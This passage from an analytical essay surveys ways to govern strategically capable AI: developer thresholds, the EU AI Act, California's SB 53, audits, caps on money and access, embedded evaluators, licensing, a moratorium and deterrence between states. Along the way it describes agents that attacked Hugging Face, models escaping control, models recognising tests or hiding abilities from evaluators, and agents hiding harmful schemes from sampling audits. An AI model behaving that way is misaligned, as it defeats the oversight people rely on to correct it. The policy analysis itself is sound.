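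A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times as effective.

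Even thresholds this specific are hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that it had was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

A threshold for strategic ability would be even harder to apply. Suppose a developer ran Barak and Edelman's two-firm comparison for a year in 20 towns, with an AI agent running one small business in each town and a human manager running the other, and set the threshold at 15 wins for the AI. An AI no better than the managers would reach 15 by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. But an AI with a 70 per cent chance of winning each contest would reach 15 only about 42 per cent of the time, so its advantage would usually go undetected. With 100 towns and a threshold of 60 wins, that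 AI would reach the threshold about 99 per cent of the time, but the test would require 200 businesses, and few companies would set up that many to test one model.

The contest takes a year, which is probably a bigger problem than its cost. Leading developers release new models every few months, so they would have replaced the tested model by the time the contest ended. A simulation would be faster, but simulated customers and rivals are a poor substitute for real ones, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

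When a test is inconclusive, a cautious developer can treat a threshold as crossed until it can show otherwise. OpenAI did this for hacking when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra. The same rule would not work for strategy yet, because without a decent test a developer could never rule out strategic superiority in a very capable model. It would have to restrict all such models, and would probably ignore the rule instead.

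Astra also shows that the consequences of crossing a threshold can be vague. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be enough for a model at the Critical level, so it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. In September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

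The threshold and the Hugging Face attack seem to have changed what OpenAI does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and says the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These are real sacrifices for a company competing with other developers. But OpenAI was still deciding how much protection was enough after it had built the model that needed it.

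A company's response to reaching a threshold can also depend on its rivals. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version of the framework divided safety experts.

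Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead. If it is not, it argues that a careful company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. This position is reasonable for one company, but if every company adopts it, none of them has to pause first.

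### What the law requires

A law could make every developer stop at the same capability threshold. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to have a framework and follow it, but let them choose the thresholds.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

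A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with these rules, but according to the copy published by Zacherl, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that companies that sign the code must always assess loss of control, harmful manipulation, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. They should also test models in an open-ended way, to find abilities nobody thought to look for. These requirements cover more of strategic ability than any other current rule. But signatories still define their own risk levels, and OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation shows how little they may offer until the Commission asks for more.

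California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses a similar threshold in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Its voluntary framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties, so the law has made the company consider smaller disasters.

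SB 53 also covers only certain kinds of incident, mainly cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system's escape from its developer's or user's control, and certain crimes, including theft and extortion, that it commits without human oversight. An agent that fixed prices, or lawfully came to dominate an industry, would fall outside the definition. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

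New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Audits will help only if auditors check whether a company's procedures reduce the danger. Anthropic plans to have an outsider check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether they reduced the danger. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and still learn nothing about an ability that no test measured.

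Auditing an agent's conduct has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI agent signs 100,000 contracts a year, and ten of them form part of a harmful scheme. An auditor who reads 500 contracts at random has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one of the ten, and might not notice anything wrong with that contract. If the company sent the largest 500 contracts to a person and let the agent sign only the smaller ones on its own, the same auditor could read every important contract. The audit would then miss only schemes made up entirely of small contracts.

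### Reserved decisions and caps

Some proposals would reserve certain decisions for people, however good AI becomes at making them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A company could similarly require people to decide on mergers, mass dismissals and any change to an AI agent's permissions. Such rules address the argument's third premise, that AI gains power people cannot match or take back, by keeping some power from passing to AI.

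The main weakness of limiting delegated authority is probably that whoever prepares a decision can have more influence than the person who makes it. If an AI system cuts 50 possible suppliers to a shortlist of three, the board may never hear about the other 47. The board could ask a second system, built on a different model, to argue for a supplier that the first one rejected. In war there may be no time for this, and a country that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't.

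Caps on money and access also address the third premise, and they depend less on human judgement. Under benwr's definition, an agent that can never control more than $10,000 isn't strategically superhuman. A cap works even when nobody understands the agent, so it partly addresses the fourth premise too.

The AI agent in the pension-fund example beat other funds by 2 percentage points in ordinary years, at the hidden risk of losing everything. If a fund worth $1 billion gave the agent only a tenth of its money, it would gain an extra $2 million in an ordinary year instead of $20 million. In a disaster, it would lose $100 million instead of $1 billion. The trustees can limit the loss this way even if they never discover the risk.

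The cap costs $18 million a year for as long as nothing goes wrong, and savers may move to a rival fund without one. Competition is therefore likely to push up a cap that one firm adopts voluntarily, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. A legal cap on every fund would hold better, but other countries might not have one. The cap also has to apply to all copies of an agent together, because 1,200 copies that may each spend $10,000 control $12 million between them.

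Some scholars would cap the money an AI agent controls by giving it a limited fund, like the Roman *peculium*. OpenAI now limits access, which is often more useful to an agent than money. It says that responsible developers should currently train their most advanced models without a live internet connection, and it tests its closed environments by having its strongest models try to break out. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach, so a company could stay below the threshold by giving a very capable model less access.

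### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company and can see its models, tests and internal records. They would make AI systems easier for people to monitor, which addresses the fourth premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having them in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

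An evaluator who was at the company every day might notice a warning sign a year before an auditor read about it. But the company would still control what the evaluator saw. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports address part of this problem. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and can publish their disagreements. However, the policy requires a full outside review only when a report on a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold leaves out important information, or when a trust that oversees the company asks for one.

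Evaluators also can't stop a project unless somebody gives them the power to do so. If they warn that a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, they can publish their view or resign. They could also fail in the way Rost describes if a model hides its abilities from its developers and the evaluators use the same tests as the developers.

### Licences and a moratorium

Under a licensing system, a company would need a government's permission before training or releasing certain models. This also answers the fourth premise, because the government would act before harm occurred instead of relying on punishment afterwards. The American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023. Anthropic has since called for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous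 AI deployments* reports. Anthropic's proposal lists biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research as catastrophic risks, but not manipulation.

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies. If the tests and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. With fewer developers, more of the economy would run on the same few models and be exposed to the same flaws. A government could reduce this problem by exempting small models or paying for the tests itself.

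A power to block releases can also come too late. It would not have stopped most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. To prevent that kind of incident, the government would have to license training or internal use, which is more intrusive and much harder to check.

A moratorium would go further and stop companies from building superintelligent systems. Only this proposal tries to keep the first two premises from coming true, by preventing AI from gaining the abilities involved. In October 2025, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

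A ban would need a line that developers must not cross, but there is no good measure of strategic ability. Strategic ability might also develop in a general model trained to write software, so a ban could come too late or forbid much useful work. The loss could be large if, for example, advanced AI would speed up medical research.

States might also cheat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that voluntary pauses by industry cannot stop governments from seeing AI as a way to gain military dominance. A treaty with inspections would be stronger than a voluntary pause. The paper compares AI chips to uranium and suggests ways to track them, such as monitoring shipments and adding features that reveal a chip's location. These measures are mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but inspectors could use the same methods to enforce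 a moratorium. They would need access to data centres all over the world, which the major powers have not agreed to.

### Deterrence between states

Without a treaty, states could threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disrupt the attempt with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They would have reason to do so because the project could threaten their survival either by succeeding or by escaping its makers' control. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this already exists.

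The scheme responds to the third premise in its most extreme form, a decisive strategic advantage. The recommended way to keep it stable is for states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack but might make an attack more tempting.

MAIM depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. A nuclear attack is usually unmistakable, whereas a bid for AI dominance may look like any other large training run. Suppose 5 of every 100 large projects are real bids for dominance, and a state's intelligence service flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects on average, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. A state that attacked after every alarm could start a war over an ordinary commercial model,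 but if it waited for certainty it might act too late, especially if the rival had spread its project over many hidden sites.

Better inspections would reduce the false alarms, but the states would still have to agree on which abilities justify an attack. If strategic ability were one of them, they would need a way to measure it, and developers' frameworks do not have one.

Deterrence between states also does little to limit the power people voluntarily hand over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with a push for national competitiveness, in which countries adopt AI weapons and carefully bring AI into military command. They list meaningful human control over such systems among the "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical solution. Even if deterrence perfectly prevented any country from dominating the others, governments might still come to depend on AI systems they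 could no longer replace.
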